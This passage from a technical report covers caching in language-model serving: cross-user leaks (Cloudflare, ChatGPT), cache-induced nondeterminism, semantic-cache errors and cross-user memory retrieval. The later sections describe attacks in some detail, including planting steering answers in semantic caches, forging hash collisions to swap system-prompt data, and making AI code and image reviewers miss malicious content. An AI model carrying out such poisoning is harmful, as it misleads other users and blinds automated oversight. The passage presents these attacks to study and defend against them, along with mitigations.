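Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine.

The status page entry, preserved in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), listed about six hours of errors with GLM-5.3 but did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare published the full explanation almost seven weeks later. Some delay was reasonable, because publishing the details earlier would have shown attackers how to exploit other SGLang servers before a fix was available. But that did not justify leaving the affected customers uninformed, and neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen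 found any statement in Cloudflare's report that it had contacted them.

### The ChatGPT leak of 20 March 2023

Three years earlier, ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a store of user information, which did not hold the model's keys and values. OpenAI kept this information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory for quick access, to avoid querying its main database for every request.

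OpenAI's servers communicated with Redis through a shared pool of connections. A server took a connection, sent a request, read the answer and returned the connection to the pool for reuse. Each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for answers, and relied on the answers arriving in the same order as the requests.

A cancellation could cause a request to be matched with the wrong answer. Suppose a server requests Alice's list of chats and cancels after sending the request but before reading the answer. The connection goes back to the pool with Alice's list still unread. The server then uses this connection to request Bob's list, reads the first answer in the queue and shows Bob the titles of Alice's chats. The bug was in redis-py, the open-source library that OpenAI used to communicate with Redis.

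Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type, and the user got an error. The leak occurred only when the type happened to match, for example when both requests were for a chat list. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a surge of cancellations, which made the rare fault common enough for people to notice.

The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window that morning. The details included names, e-mail and payment addresses, and card types, expiry dates and last four digits, but not full card numbers. OpenAI thought very few people's details had reached a stranger, because somebody had to open a misdirected confirmation e-mail or visit the subscription page during those hours. It said both kinds of exposure could also have happened before 20 March.

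OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day, published its explanation the same week and notified the users whose payment information might have been exposed. It also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check is harder to add to a KV cache. A billing record can include an account name, but a page of keys and values contains only numbers, so the engine has to keep a separate, accurate record of who owns each page.

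The two incidents have a similar cause. In each, a request was rejected or canceled, and the software then reused a shared resource that still contained someone else's data. The result was in the expected format, so no error appeared.

### Leaks by inference and leaks by fault

The timing attacks on prefix caches are leaks by inference. The attacker has to guess the text and learns only whether the guess was right. In a leak by fault, the service sends the content itself in a single reply to someone who may not have wanted it.

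Faults are rarer because they happen only when the software doesn't work as designed, while a shared cache leaks information by inference whenever it does. Faults are also harder to find from outside. The Stanford audit used short prompts and one-token replies, so it could not have detected a fault that starts above 681,280 tokens and appears in the wording of the reply.

Anyone with an account who knew about the fault could have exploited it by repeatedly sending over-long prompts to GLM-5.3 and collecting the replies, although they couldn't have chosen whose data came back. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did this deliberately, and the affected requests looked like normal work with long texts.

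It can be difficult to establish whether a fault has caused a leak at all. During an outage of Anthropic's Claude models on 5 June 2026, users reported replies that had nothing to do with their prompts, and in one widely shared case a stranger's task seemed to appear in the reply. The security company cside, which collected these reports, wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed any exposure of data between users. The reports are weak evidence of a leak, because a malfunctioning model can also invent a plausible task that nobody sent. The recipient cannot tell the difference unless the person who wrote the original prompt comes forward and recognises it.

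## How cache contents change a model's answers

Prefix caching can change a reply even when it works as designed and nobody else's text is involved. This happens because computers round their results, and a cache hit changes where the rounding happens. In exact arithmetic, a hit would change only the speed.

### How rounding changes a word

GPUs do most of their arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a model's score for the token "yes" is 10.0 plus four terms of 0.04. The result depends on whether the computer adds the small terms one at a time or adds them to each other first:

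$$(((10.0 + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04 \to 10.0$$

$$10.0 + (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) \to 10.2$$

In the first line, each 10.04 rounds back to 10.0, so the small terms have no effect on the total. In the second, the small terms are added together first, giving 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If the token "no" has a score of 10.1, the model answers "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. Real hardware keeps more digits while it adds, so its errors are much smaller, but a model does billions of additions for every token.

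Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how a cache hit can change the order of addition. Some attention programs add up keys in blocks of 32 and handle cached keys separately from new ones. If a prompt has 128 tokens and none are cached, the program adds four full blocks. If 80 are cached, it splits those into blocks of 32, 32 and 16, and the 48 new ones into blocks of 32 and 16, so the same terms are grouped differently.

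In a conversation, the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies can also differ slightly from recomputed ones before the server starts processing the new request. The server computed them one token at a time, while generating the replies. If it has to recompute them, it processes the whole conversation in large batches, often with a different GPU program, or kernel.

Most of these differences have no visible effect because the best token leads by a wide margin. Let $m$ be the lead of the best token over the second best, and $\delta$ the change that the cache makes to this lead. The choice flips only if

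$$m + \delta < 0,$$

which takes a near-tie when $\delta$ is small. But once one token has changed, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the reply can go elsewhere.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", using greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which also changes how kernels group their additions. An experiment on caching has to exclude this effect, for example by sending one request at a time.

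### Eighty tool-use episodes, with and without the cache

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), published in September and since revised, did this with 80 episodes from a tool-use benchmark. In each episode, a model works through several user requests by calling simulated programs. Each step resends the conversation so far, and an episode has about ten steps, so almost the whole prompt can hit the cache after the first step. The researchers sent one request at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on vLLM and on llama.cpp, an open-source engine often used to run models on personal computers.

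Every episode was run twice in each of ten configurations with prefix reuse off. All 277,280 tokens matched, and so did the probabilities the model assigned to them. This rules out sampling, batching and unexplained hardware noise as causes of any difference that appears with the cache on.

Many episodes took a different course when cache reuse was on. The main experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp with its weights stored at four levels of precision. Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, lets a model fit on a smaller machine. The researchers ran the episodes in ten random orders and compared each run with one that recomputed everything. As a simpler test, they also ran 100 maths problems with and without reuse.

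| Weights | Episodes that diverged | Median change in the best token's lead | Maths replies that differed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 | 43 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 | 43 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 | 60 |

On vLLM, which ran only 16-bit weights, 62.5% of episodes diverged for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The first difference usually came within the first four requests.

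These percentages count a whole episode as divergent if even one token differs, which explains much of the gap between episodes and single questions. In a larger maths test with 16-bit weights, 3.5% of replies differed. At that rate, $1 - 0.965^{10}$, or about 30%, of episodes with ten independent requests would contain at least one difference. This estimate is rough, because the tasks are different and the same calculation for 4-bit weights would predict almost 100%.

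The recorded scores suggest that quantisation causes more flips mainly by increasing the cache's effect on the scores, rather than by producing more near-ties. From 16-bit to 3-bit weights, the average change in the lead grew 4.9-fold, while near-ties became about 1.2 times as common. With 4-bit weights, flips occurred at 19 of the 42 positions where the lead was below 0.1 and at none of the 8,038 where it was above 3.

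To test whether the rounded weights themselves caused the extra divergence, the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept their values almost unchanged but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, about the level of the original 16-bit model. Most of the extra divergence therefore comes from how llama.cpp computes with quantised weights, and another engine might behave differently. One possible reason is that its kernels for these weights round intermediate results to 8 bits, which can enlarge a tiny difference if it pushes a number over a rounding step. The researchers did not test this separately.

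### A second cache inside llama.cpp

The study also compared two runs, both with prefix reuse on. In the original ten configurations, 8.8% to 77.5% of episodes changed when the researchers repeated them, which made cached serving look random.

On llama.cpp, the main cause was a second cache, added in October 2025, that keeps whole conversation states in the computer's ordinary memory, up to 8 GiB by default. When a request arrives, the engine looks for the stored conversation with the most similar beginning. The match depends on everything the server has processed and not yet discarded, so the same request can start from different stored data at different times.

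The researchers changed only this setting, with 4-bit weights and the episodes in their standard order. Between two consecutive runs, 31 of 80 episodes differed with the second cache at its default and one differed with it off, a difference of 37.5 percentage points. That one episode was the first, which began with an empty cache in one run and with leftovers from the previous run in the other. When the researchers put a complete run without prefix reuse between the two, 77.5% of episodes differed with the second cache on, but still only one with it off. The size of the effect also depends on the order of the episodes. In five random orders, measured on another machine, 20.0% to 28.7% differed.

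To check for remaining randomness, the researchers restored the cache to a known state before each comparison. They served each of the 100 maths problems twice from the cache and twice by recomputing, at all four precisions and in three separate sessions. The two cached replies always matched each other, and so did the two recomputed ones, but the cached replies still differed from the recomputed ones on the 2 to 60 problems shown in the table. In a similar test with whole episodes, the researchers overwrote the cache with a fixed text before each episode. The cached runs then matched in every token, regardless of episode order.

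So the server was deterministic once its cache state was fixed, but the request does not include that state. By the opening definition, the service was therefore not stateless in content. Users also have little control over the state. llama.cpp has a command for erasing the cache, but when the researchers tried it, the command returned a success message and left the cached data in place. They noticed only because later replies still listed cached tokens.

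### Different answers, but not measurably worse ones

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect on vLLM. Each test used greedy decoding on 200 maths questions that shared a long opening. Turning prefix caching on changed the text of 51.5% of replies for Qwen3-8B, 41.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.0% for Mistral 7B. Verma repeated only the Qwen test, five times, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

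These rates are far above the 3.5% for single maths questions on llama.cpp with 16-bit weights, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the engine and workload. Verma did not establish which part of the cached path caused the differences. Caching also changes how the engine schedules work, which can change how requests are grouped. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for few of the differences, because unchanged reruns differed in under 1% of cases in another of Verma's experiments with the same model and engine.

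When caching changes a reply, the new reply often gives the same solution in different words. In a further experiment with three models and 1,000 questions each, Verma found that caching changed 34% to 47% of replies, while average accuracy changed by −0.1, +0.9 and 0.0 percentage points. These accuracy changes are small compared with the variation between groups of questions. The answers to between 1.1% and 2.0% of questions went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

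*Same Request, Different Answer* reached the same conclusion with fewer changed answers. Across 1,300 comparisons, 20 answers switched between right and wrong: 13 were right only with the cache, and seven only without it. The net gain from the cache was 0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to +1.15), which could easily be chance. The study's first scoring program made the number of switches look about four times as large because it rejected many correct answers for their format.

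Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested a different set of reasoning problems and also found changes in both directions and no clear shift in accuracy. When Lorup moved caches between the two kinds of run, the divergence moved with them.

An earlier study, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026), had a different result. It compared decoding with and without a KV cache on three older models and reported a systematic bias in accuracy under most conditions. Unlike the later studies, it did not check that each method reproduced its own results, but the bias may be real for those models. All of this evidence comes from short reasoning problems. The tool-use episodes don't establish what happens in longer tasks, because the models succeeded in at most 18.8% of them, too few to detect a modest change.

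None of these studies suggests that another user's content entered an answer, as it did in the Cloudflare leak. A prefix hit needs identical tokens, so the stored data encodes only text that is already in the new prompt. An earlier request, which may be a stranger's if all customers share a cache, can change only how much of the prompt the server recomputes. That can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but this choice carries very little information.

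Even if a provider delays cache hits to hide them, someone who knows how the server answers when it recomputes everything could recognise a hit from changes in the reply's wording. On a busy server, this sign would be unreliable because batching can also change the wording.

### Repeating an evaluation or an incident

Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the wrong file. An engineer resends the logged prompt with the same model and settings, and this time the agent behaves correctly. The log may still be accurate and the fault real, because the server's cache now holds different data. The company has to save the first reply when the agent produces it, since resending the prompt may not reproduce it.

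If a team evaluates two prompts on a shared service at different times, part of the difference in results may come from what the service processed in between. Judging by the accuracy results, averages over many questions are fairly reliable, but claims about individual questions are not. Server load can also change answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got a different final answer on 33 of 1,319 maths problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also change greedy replies, especially in models that write out long reasoning.

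Verma suggests deciding first what has to be reproducible. A research result may need only the same average within a stated margin. A software update may need the same share of correct answers on the task it serves. Investigating a single failure may require identical tokens. The record needed to reproduce them includes the cache state, the order of earlier requests and the requests processed at the same time, as well as the model, software and hardware versions.

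A customer of a shared service can't collect such a record, since much of it concerns other customers. The provider could, but keeping data about past traffic may conflict with a promise of zero retention. A count of cached tokens is an easier but partial substitute, which shows whether a reply used the cache but not how the server computed the stored data. The count isn't always available. In the September study, vLLM 0.11.0 left the count empty while its log showed hit rates of 87% to 99%.

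People who run their own server can reset it before each test. Restarting llama.cpp took 2.2 seconds. Turning off only its second cache raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while recomputing every prompt raised it to 0.871 seconds. These steps make a fixed sequence of requests repeatable. But the server still processes cached and recomputed prompts differently, so the same request can get a different answer when different requests come before it.

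### Deterministic serving and its price

To remove the difference and keep the cache, the engine has to add numbers in the same order on both paths. Thinking Machines Lab published a way to do this in September 2025, using kernels it calls batch-invariant. These kernels fix the order of additions for each token, no matter how many other tokens the server is processing.

For attention, this takes two changes. First, the engine writes the new keys and values into the cache before it computes attention, so that old and new form one sequence. Second, it divides this sequence into pieces of fixed size. Engines usually choose the number of pieces based on how busy the GPU is, so they might split 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. A fixed size of 256 always gives pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical,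 but in a speed test, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 42.

SGLang and vLLM both built optional modes on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the two fastest versions, but with prefix caching switched off, so the figure doesn't show how keeping or losing the cache affects speed. In more recent tests across several workloads, Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns, with latency per output token at 1.59 to 6.34 times normal for SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times normal for vLLM's. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where requests queue up and a slower engine falls further and further behind.

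*LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request in a batch needed determinism, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. Its method generates tokens with the fast kernels. It then checks them using a fixed order of additions and redoes any that don't match, but only for requests that need determinism.

Other researchers have tried to keep the fast kernels for everyone. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch instead of changing the kernels, and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's latency. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that replies differ because engines switch between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes these choices in advance for a given workload. Latency is then 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, and replies stayed identical in tests that varied how much of the prompt hit the cache. If the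 traffic changes and the settings don't, latency can be far higher, up to 4.17 times that of well-chosen settings in one test. Replies also match only as long as the hardware, software and settings stay the same.

Deterministic modes are now widely available to people who run their own servers, but neither SGLang nor vLLM uses one by default. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six supported attention programs. Four of them also work with its prefix cache, but FlashInfer, one of the most common, does not. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The feature previously required an H100 or newer.

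It is less clear whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode fully covers the cache. In August 2026, vLLM's list of planned work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, still listed prefix caching support as "nice to have". Xin and colleagues ran the mode with prefix caching on and got identical output in every test that applied. Some of their cache tests did not apply to vLLM because the test prompt was too short to fill its 16-token blocks.

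A deterministic mode that covers the cache prevents earlier requests from changing the text of a reply, at least on one fixed installation. It doesn't prevent them from affecting the reply's timing, so the operator still needs separate caches.

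## Reused answers and tool results

A prefix cache can at most change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied, but a semantic cache replaces the whole answer. It returns one that the model wrote for an earlier question, possibly from another user, and the model never processes the new question. If the two questions need different answers, the reply is wrong even though the software worked as designed.

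### How a semantic cache chooses an answer

GPTCache, released in 2023, set the pattern for later designs. It finds the stored question whose embedding is closest to the new question's embedding. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new question, its embedding and the answer.

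Suppose an airline's cache holds the question "Can I get a refund before my flight leaves?" and the answer is yes. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the problem. Let the stored question be (6, 4, 1), where the small last number reflects the word "before". The same question with "after" might be (6, 4, −1), and the similarity is

$$\frac{6 \cdot 6 + 4 \cdot 4 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{53}\,\sqrt{53}} = \frac{51}{53} \approx 0.96.$$

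This passes the threshold, so the cache returns the stored answer, and a passenger who has missed the flight is told to expect a refund. Another passenger asks, "I can't travel tomorrow, will I get my money back?" If this question's embedding is (4, 6, 1), the similarity is only 49/53, or 0.92, although the stored answer is right for this question. A threshold of 0.95 would reject this correct match and keep the wrong one.

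In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a cache hit valid if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. When an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, no similarity threshold can accept the valid match and reject the invalid one. A better method of comparing the vectors helps only if the embedding preserves the detail needed to tell them apart.

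Such errors are common at loose thresholds. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested GPTCache's matching on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that didn't fit the question. A stricter set-up reduced this to 3% but found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused.

No single threshold suits all traffic, either. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested fixed thresholds on five streams of queries. At 0.97, the cache gave wrong answers to about 5% of all queries in the worst case. Raising the threshold to 0.99 halved the hit rate on chat prompts, from 65.6% to 32.3%, and up to 2.6% of queries still got wrong answers.

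Their own system, Surplus, lets the operator set a limit on the share of queries that get a wrong answer. It sends a random fraction $\phi$ of would-be hits to the model anyway and counts how many of the stored answers, $A$, would have been wrong. The estimated number of wrong answers already served is then

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\, A.$$

When $\phi$ is 5%, each error found in a check implies about 19 others that reached users. If the estimated total exceeds the limit, Surplus applies a stricter standard for reusing cached answers. It stayed within error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on all five streams. On search queries with a 1% limit, it answered 6.9% from the cache, while the fixed threshold of 0.97 answered 23.2% but exceeded the limit.

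The check uses the model's fresh answer as its standard, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. A limit on the average error rate also doesn't control who gets the wrong answers. If an attacker chooses the question, everybody who asks it may get a wrong answer while the overall error rate stays below 1%.

### Planting answers for other users

Wu, Ying and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the reply-order attack, examined ten programs that serve language models or cache their answers. Their paper, *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, describes six attacks in two classes. Fraud attacks give users a reply the attacker has chosen, and integrity attacks make an automated reviewer miss something.

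| Attack | Class | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace part of a system prompt | Fraud | vLLM | The planted text changed later replies |
| Plant answers in a semantic cache | Fraud | GPTCache | 66% of test questions hit a planted entry, on average |
| The same, with retrieved documents in the prompt | Fraud | GPTCache | 92% of hits returned a planted answer |
| Substitute a harmless prompt for a known one | Integrity | vLLM | A code reviewer missed a malicious package |
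| Hide one block of a prompt | Integrity | vLLM | The code reviewer missed the package again |
| Substitute one image for another | Integrity | vLLM | An image reviewer missed a banned photo |

An attacker needs only an ordinary account to plant an answer in a semantic cache. The attacker sends a question similar to one that other customers will ask, with added text that steers the reply. The model writes the misleading answer, and the cache stores it.

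In the GPTCache test, the victims were 100 customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, and the planted answers steered them to a competitor. The hit rate peaked at 72% with more than 500 planted entries, although the paper's introduction gives 75%. Generating 500 entries cost about $0.75. Wu and colleagues did not mix honest and planted entries in the cache, so the planted ones did not have to compete with honest ones for the closest match. On a busy service, honest entries would probably be the closest match for some of these requests.

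Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the weakness is built into the method. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output, so nobody can gradually edit a text to bring its hash closer to another's. But an embedding has to keep similar texts close together, so an attacker can tell which edits bring a text's embedding closer to the target's.

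They also derive a lower limit on errors. If a stored answer is right for a share $c$ of all queries and the cache returns it for a share $h$, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hit}) \ge 1 - \frac{c}{h}.$$

An answer that is right for 2% of all queries but is returned for 2.5% of them is wrong at least a fifth of the times it is returned. The formula also applies to honest traffic, but it gives no useful limit when $h$ is smaller than $c$.

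In tests with 50 ordinary questions, an automated search for misleading wording produced cache entries that matched 83% to 87% of the questions in GPTCache and 78% to 88% in caches on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Attacks on agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling tools, reduced the share of correct tool choices from 93.2% to 8.7%. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news and the agent sold shares, because the matching cache entry contained an order to sell.

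Giving each user a separate cache keeps an attacker's entry from reaching other users, but reduces cache hits. A secret salt is much less effective in a cache that matches similar questions than in a prefix cache. Adding the same secret text to every question before embedding it cut the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, because similar questions remain similar after the addition.

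GPTCache accepted a patch from Wu and colleagues that lets operators have a language model review each cache hit. In their test, this reduced the average rate of planted hits from 66% to 27%. The review adds 0.2 to 3 seconds, so it can use up much of the time the cache saves.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* proposes a cheaper check. A planted question consists of a normal question and some extra text, so deleting the extra part should bring it closer to what the victim asked. For a stored question $k$, a new question $q$ and shortened versions $s$ of $k$, the test computes

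$$\max_s \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q)),$$

where $E$ is the embedding. A clearly positive value is suspicious. Since a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also produce one, a second test looks for signs that the deleted text shaped the stored answer. Together, the tests blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate ones, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per hit. The method assumes that the model answers the normal question correctly when nobody has added anything to it, so an attacker can still use questions that the model already gets wrong.

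### When different inputs get the same key

A cache that requires an exact match can also return the wrong entry if it compares short hashes instead of the full inputs. Two different inputs can have the same hash, which is called a collision, and the cache then treats them as the same input.

The version of vLLM that Wu and colleagues attacked used Python's built-in hash for its prefix cache. That hash was designed for speed, and from Python 3.12 onwards it gave the same result for the same tokens on every machine. An attacker could therefore search for a collision on their own computer, which took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05. The model then used the keys and values of the attacker's text in place of those for part of the system prompt. SGLang's prefix cache did not have this weakness because its radix tree compares the tokens themselves.

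vLLM's developers first added an option to include a random number in the hashes, which prevents attackers from calculating collisions in advance. They later added the option of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. By Wu and colleagues' figures it adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most a millisecond for a prompt of 5,000 tokens. The developers of AIBrix, another serving program, also adopted random numbers.

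Even a strong hash fails if the program leaves out part of the input. vLLM used to hash an image's pixels without its width and height, so a 30-by-100-pixel image could have the same hash as a 100-by-30 one. GCVE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* lists 0.9.0 as the first fixed version.

SGLang had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-10775, in its `data_hash` function. According to the report in VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning*, SGLang hashed the numbers that represent images, video or sound but ignored how they were grouped, so [1, 2], [3, 4, 5] got the same key as [1, 2, 3], [4, 5]. The key also didn't identify the customer, and SGLang kept only 64 of the hash's 256 bits.

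The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-10775 Detail* (2026), rates the danger much lower than the report's title suggests. It gives a severity of 1.1 out of 10, describes the attack as local and difficult, and classifies it as denial of service. A proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance on 17 June. The list example proves that keys can clash, but not that an outsider could change another user's answer. Wu and colleagues had separately altered a few pixels to produce two images with the same 64-bit hash in SGLang, so the shortened hash is a practical weakness when an attacker supplies both images.

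The effect of shortening a hash is easy to calculate. With $N$ possible values, the first accidental collision comes on average after about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{2}}$$

inputs. That is 5.4 billion for 64 bits and only 321 for 16 bits. LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for engines such as vLLM, used 16 bits to identify images. In VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, the reporter measured a first collision after about 260 image identifiers on average. If the surrounding text also matches, the model can answer a question about one customer's picture from the stored data of another's. Ordinary traffic is enough to cause this, without any attacker.

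### Caching what tools return

Agents often repeat searches, page downloads and database queries. In a set of film recommendation requests, *ToolCaching* found that over 40% of tool calls were repeats. If a user asks for the top five films and then for the top five science fiction films, the agent may look up the same film twice.

The simplest cache uses the tool's name and arguments as the key and deletes each result after a set time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested such a cache, with a ten-minute limit, on records from working agents. The cache removed 35.2% of redundant searches in a question-answering agent and reduced total search time by 19.3%. In another agent, it removed 11.65% of redundant page downloads.

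Caching is safe only for tool calls that look something up. If an agent sends the same message twice on purpose, a cache could return the first confirmation and never send the second message. *ToolCaching* uses a language model to separate requests for information from commands, and caches only the results of requests for information. The model labels calls with nearly 90% accuracy, which still leaves a fair number of mistakes, and a command mislabeled as a request for information could be skipped.

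Stale results are the most obvious problem with the calls that remain. The default lifetimes in *ToolCaching* are 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for calculations and 3,600 for settled knowledge. If a share price changes at random times, on average every ten seconds, a copy kept for 60 seconds is out of date for about 83% of requests spread evenly over that minute. Expiry alone fails when an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, because the second read can return the old text. The cache has to delete the stored copy as soon as the edit succeeds.

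Ignoring permissions can cause a more serious error. A personnel manager and a trainee may both search the company's files for "salary review", with the same tool and arguments, but they should get different results. If the cache key leaves out the user's access rights, the trainee can receive the manager's documents.

A cache can also spread a poisoned result. If someone briefly replaces a web page's text, an agent that fetches the page during that time stores the false version, and other agents may receive that version after the owner has fixed the page. An attacker can poison a semantic cache without controlling the page.

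There is little public evidence on how often these failures occur in tool-result caches. Measurements from working agents cover savings, and the reported hijackings took place in laboratory tests. The 2023 ChatGPT leak came from a mix-up on a shared connection, not from an incomplete cache key.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, now has rules for some of these stores. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026, version of 28 July) covers lists of available tools and prompts, and the contents of resources such as files. The server sets how long a result stays fresh and whether it is public or private. A cache may give a public result to anyone, but it must not share a private one between different authorisations, such as different access tokens. The server can also announce a change, which makes the stored copy stale immediately.

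These rules have gaps. Results of tool calls are not on the list of cacheable results, so developers who cache them have to write their own rules. A gateway that uses one access token for all its users gives them a single authorisation, much as OpenRouter's shared credentials merged its users' prompt caches. If a server wrongly marks a personal result as public, a cache that follows the protocol can still leak it. However, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the standard Python software is cautious by default and marks every result as private and immediately stale.

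### What belongs in the key

A cache can safely reuse a result only if everything the result depends on is the same, or differs in ways that don't matter. Let $z$ stand for all these inputs, $f(z)$ for the correct result and $K(z)$ for the key. The rule is then

$$K(z_1) = K(z_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z_1) \text{ and } f(z_2) \text{ are interchangeable.}$$

For a chatbot's answer, $z$ includes the earlier conversation, the system prompt, the model version, any retrieved documents and the user's access rights. The answer to "What about the second one?", for example, depends on the messages before it. For a tool result, $z$ also includes the state of the outside world, which no key can fully capture, so an expiry time serves as a rough substitute.

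Each field added to the cache key can reduce the number of hits. If 200 employees each ask an agent for the same document five times, a shared entry serves 999 of the 1,000 requests. If the key includes the employee's name, each person's first request is a miss, and the cache serves 800. If access depends only on which of four departments an employee belongs to, the key can use the department instead of the name, and the cache serves 996. If each employee asked only once, the key with names would produce no hits.

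A semantic cache can require exact matches for the user or department, the model version and the system prompt, and allow similarity only in the wording of the question. This stops one user or department from receiving another's answers, but the airline's cache would still confuse "before" with "after" in questions from the same passenger.

An unnecessary field in the key wastes money and time, which the operator can see in the hit rate. A missing field is harder to detect, because the cache returns a fluent answer to the wrong question and the hit rate doesn't reveal the error. MCP prevents one such error by forbidding clients to cache a result if the server asked for further information before returning it, since that information is not part of the key.

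## Searchable stores of past conversations

If a user mentions being vegetarian, a service with a retrieval store can save a note and add it to the model's prompt when the user returns. The assistant can then use that fact, although the model's weights have not changed.

### How a past conversation gets into the prompt

Services differ in the details, but a typical memory feature works like this:

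1. After an exchange, the service decides what to keep. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, compare three choices: the user's own words, a list of key personal facts, and a one-sentence summary of the session.
2. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a vector.
3. The service saves the text, the vector and a label for the owner in a vector database, which can find nearby vectors quickly.
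4. When the user sends a new request, the service embeds it and looks for the closest vectors among the entries with that user's label.
5. It adds the text of the best few entries to the prompt, and the model answers.

As in a semantic cache, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, here between the embedding $q$ of the request and the embedding $e$ of an entry:

$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\| \, \|e\|}.$$

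Suppose Alice asks what to cook tonight, and the embedding of her question is (3, 4, 0). The service retrieves the two closest entries from a store that holds three:

| Owner | Stored note | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Eats low-salt meals since a heart attack | (5, 12, 0) | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| Alice | Is allergic to peanuts | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Alice | Takes the train to Leeds on Fridays | (0, 3, 4) | 12/25 = 0.48 |

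With the owner filter, the prompt gets Alice's two notes. The one about the train is useless here but harmless. If a programmer forgets the filter, the prompt gets Bob's note and the one about peanuts. Nothing in the prompt shows that Bob's note is about somebody else, so the model may generate a reply asking Alice how she is doing after her heart attack. No error appears, because the search ran as programmed.

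*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that *MemLeak*, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. In experiments with invented users, three measures each stopped the leak: a separate store for each user, a filter on the owner label, and a check of who owns the retrieved text.

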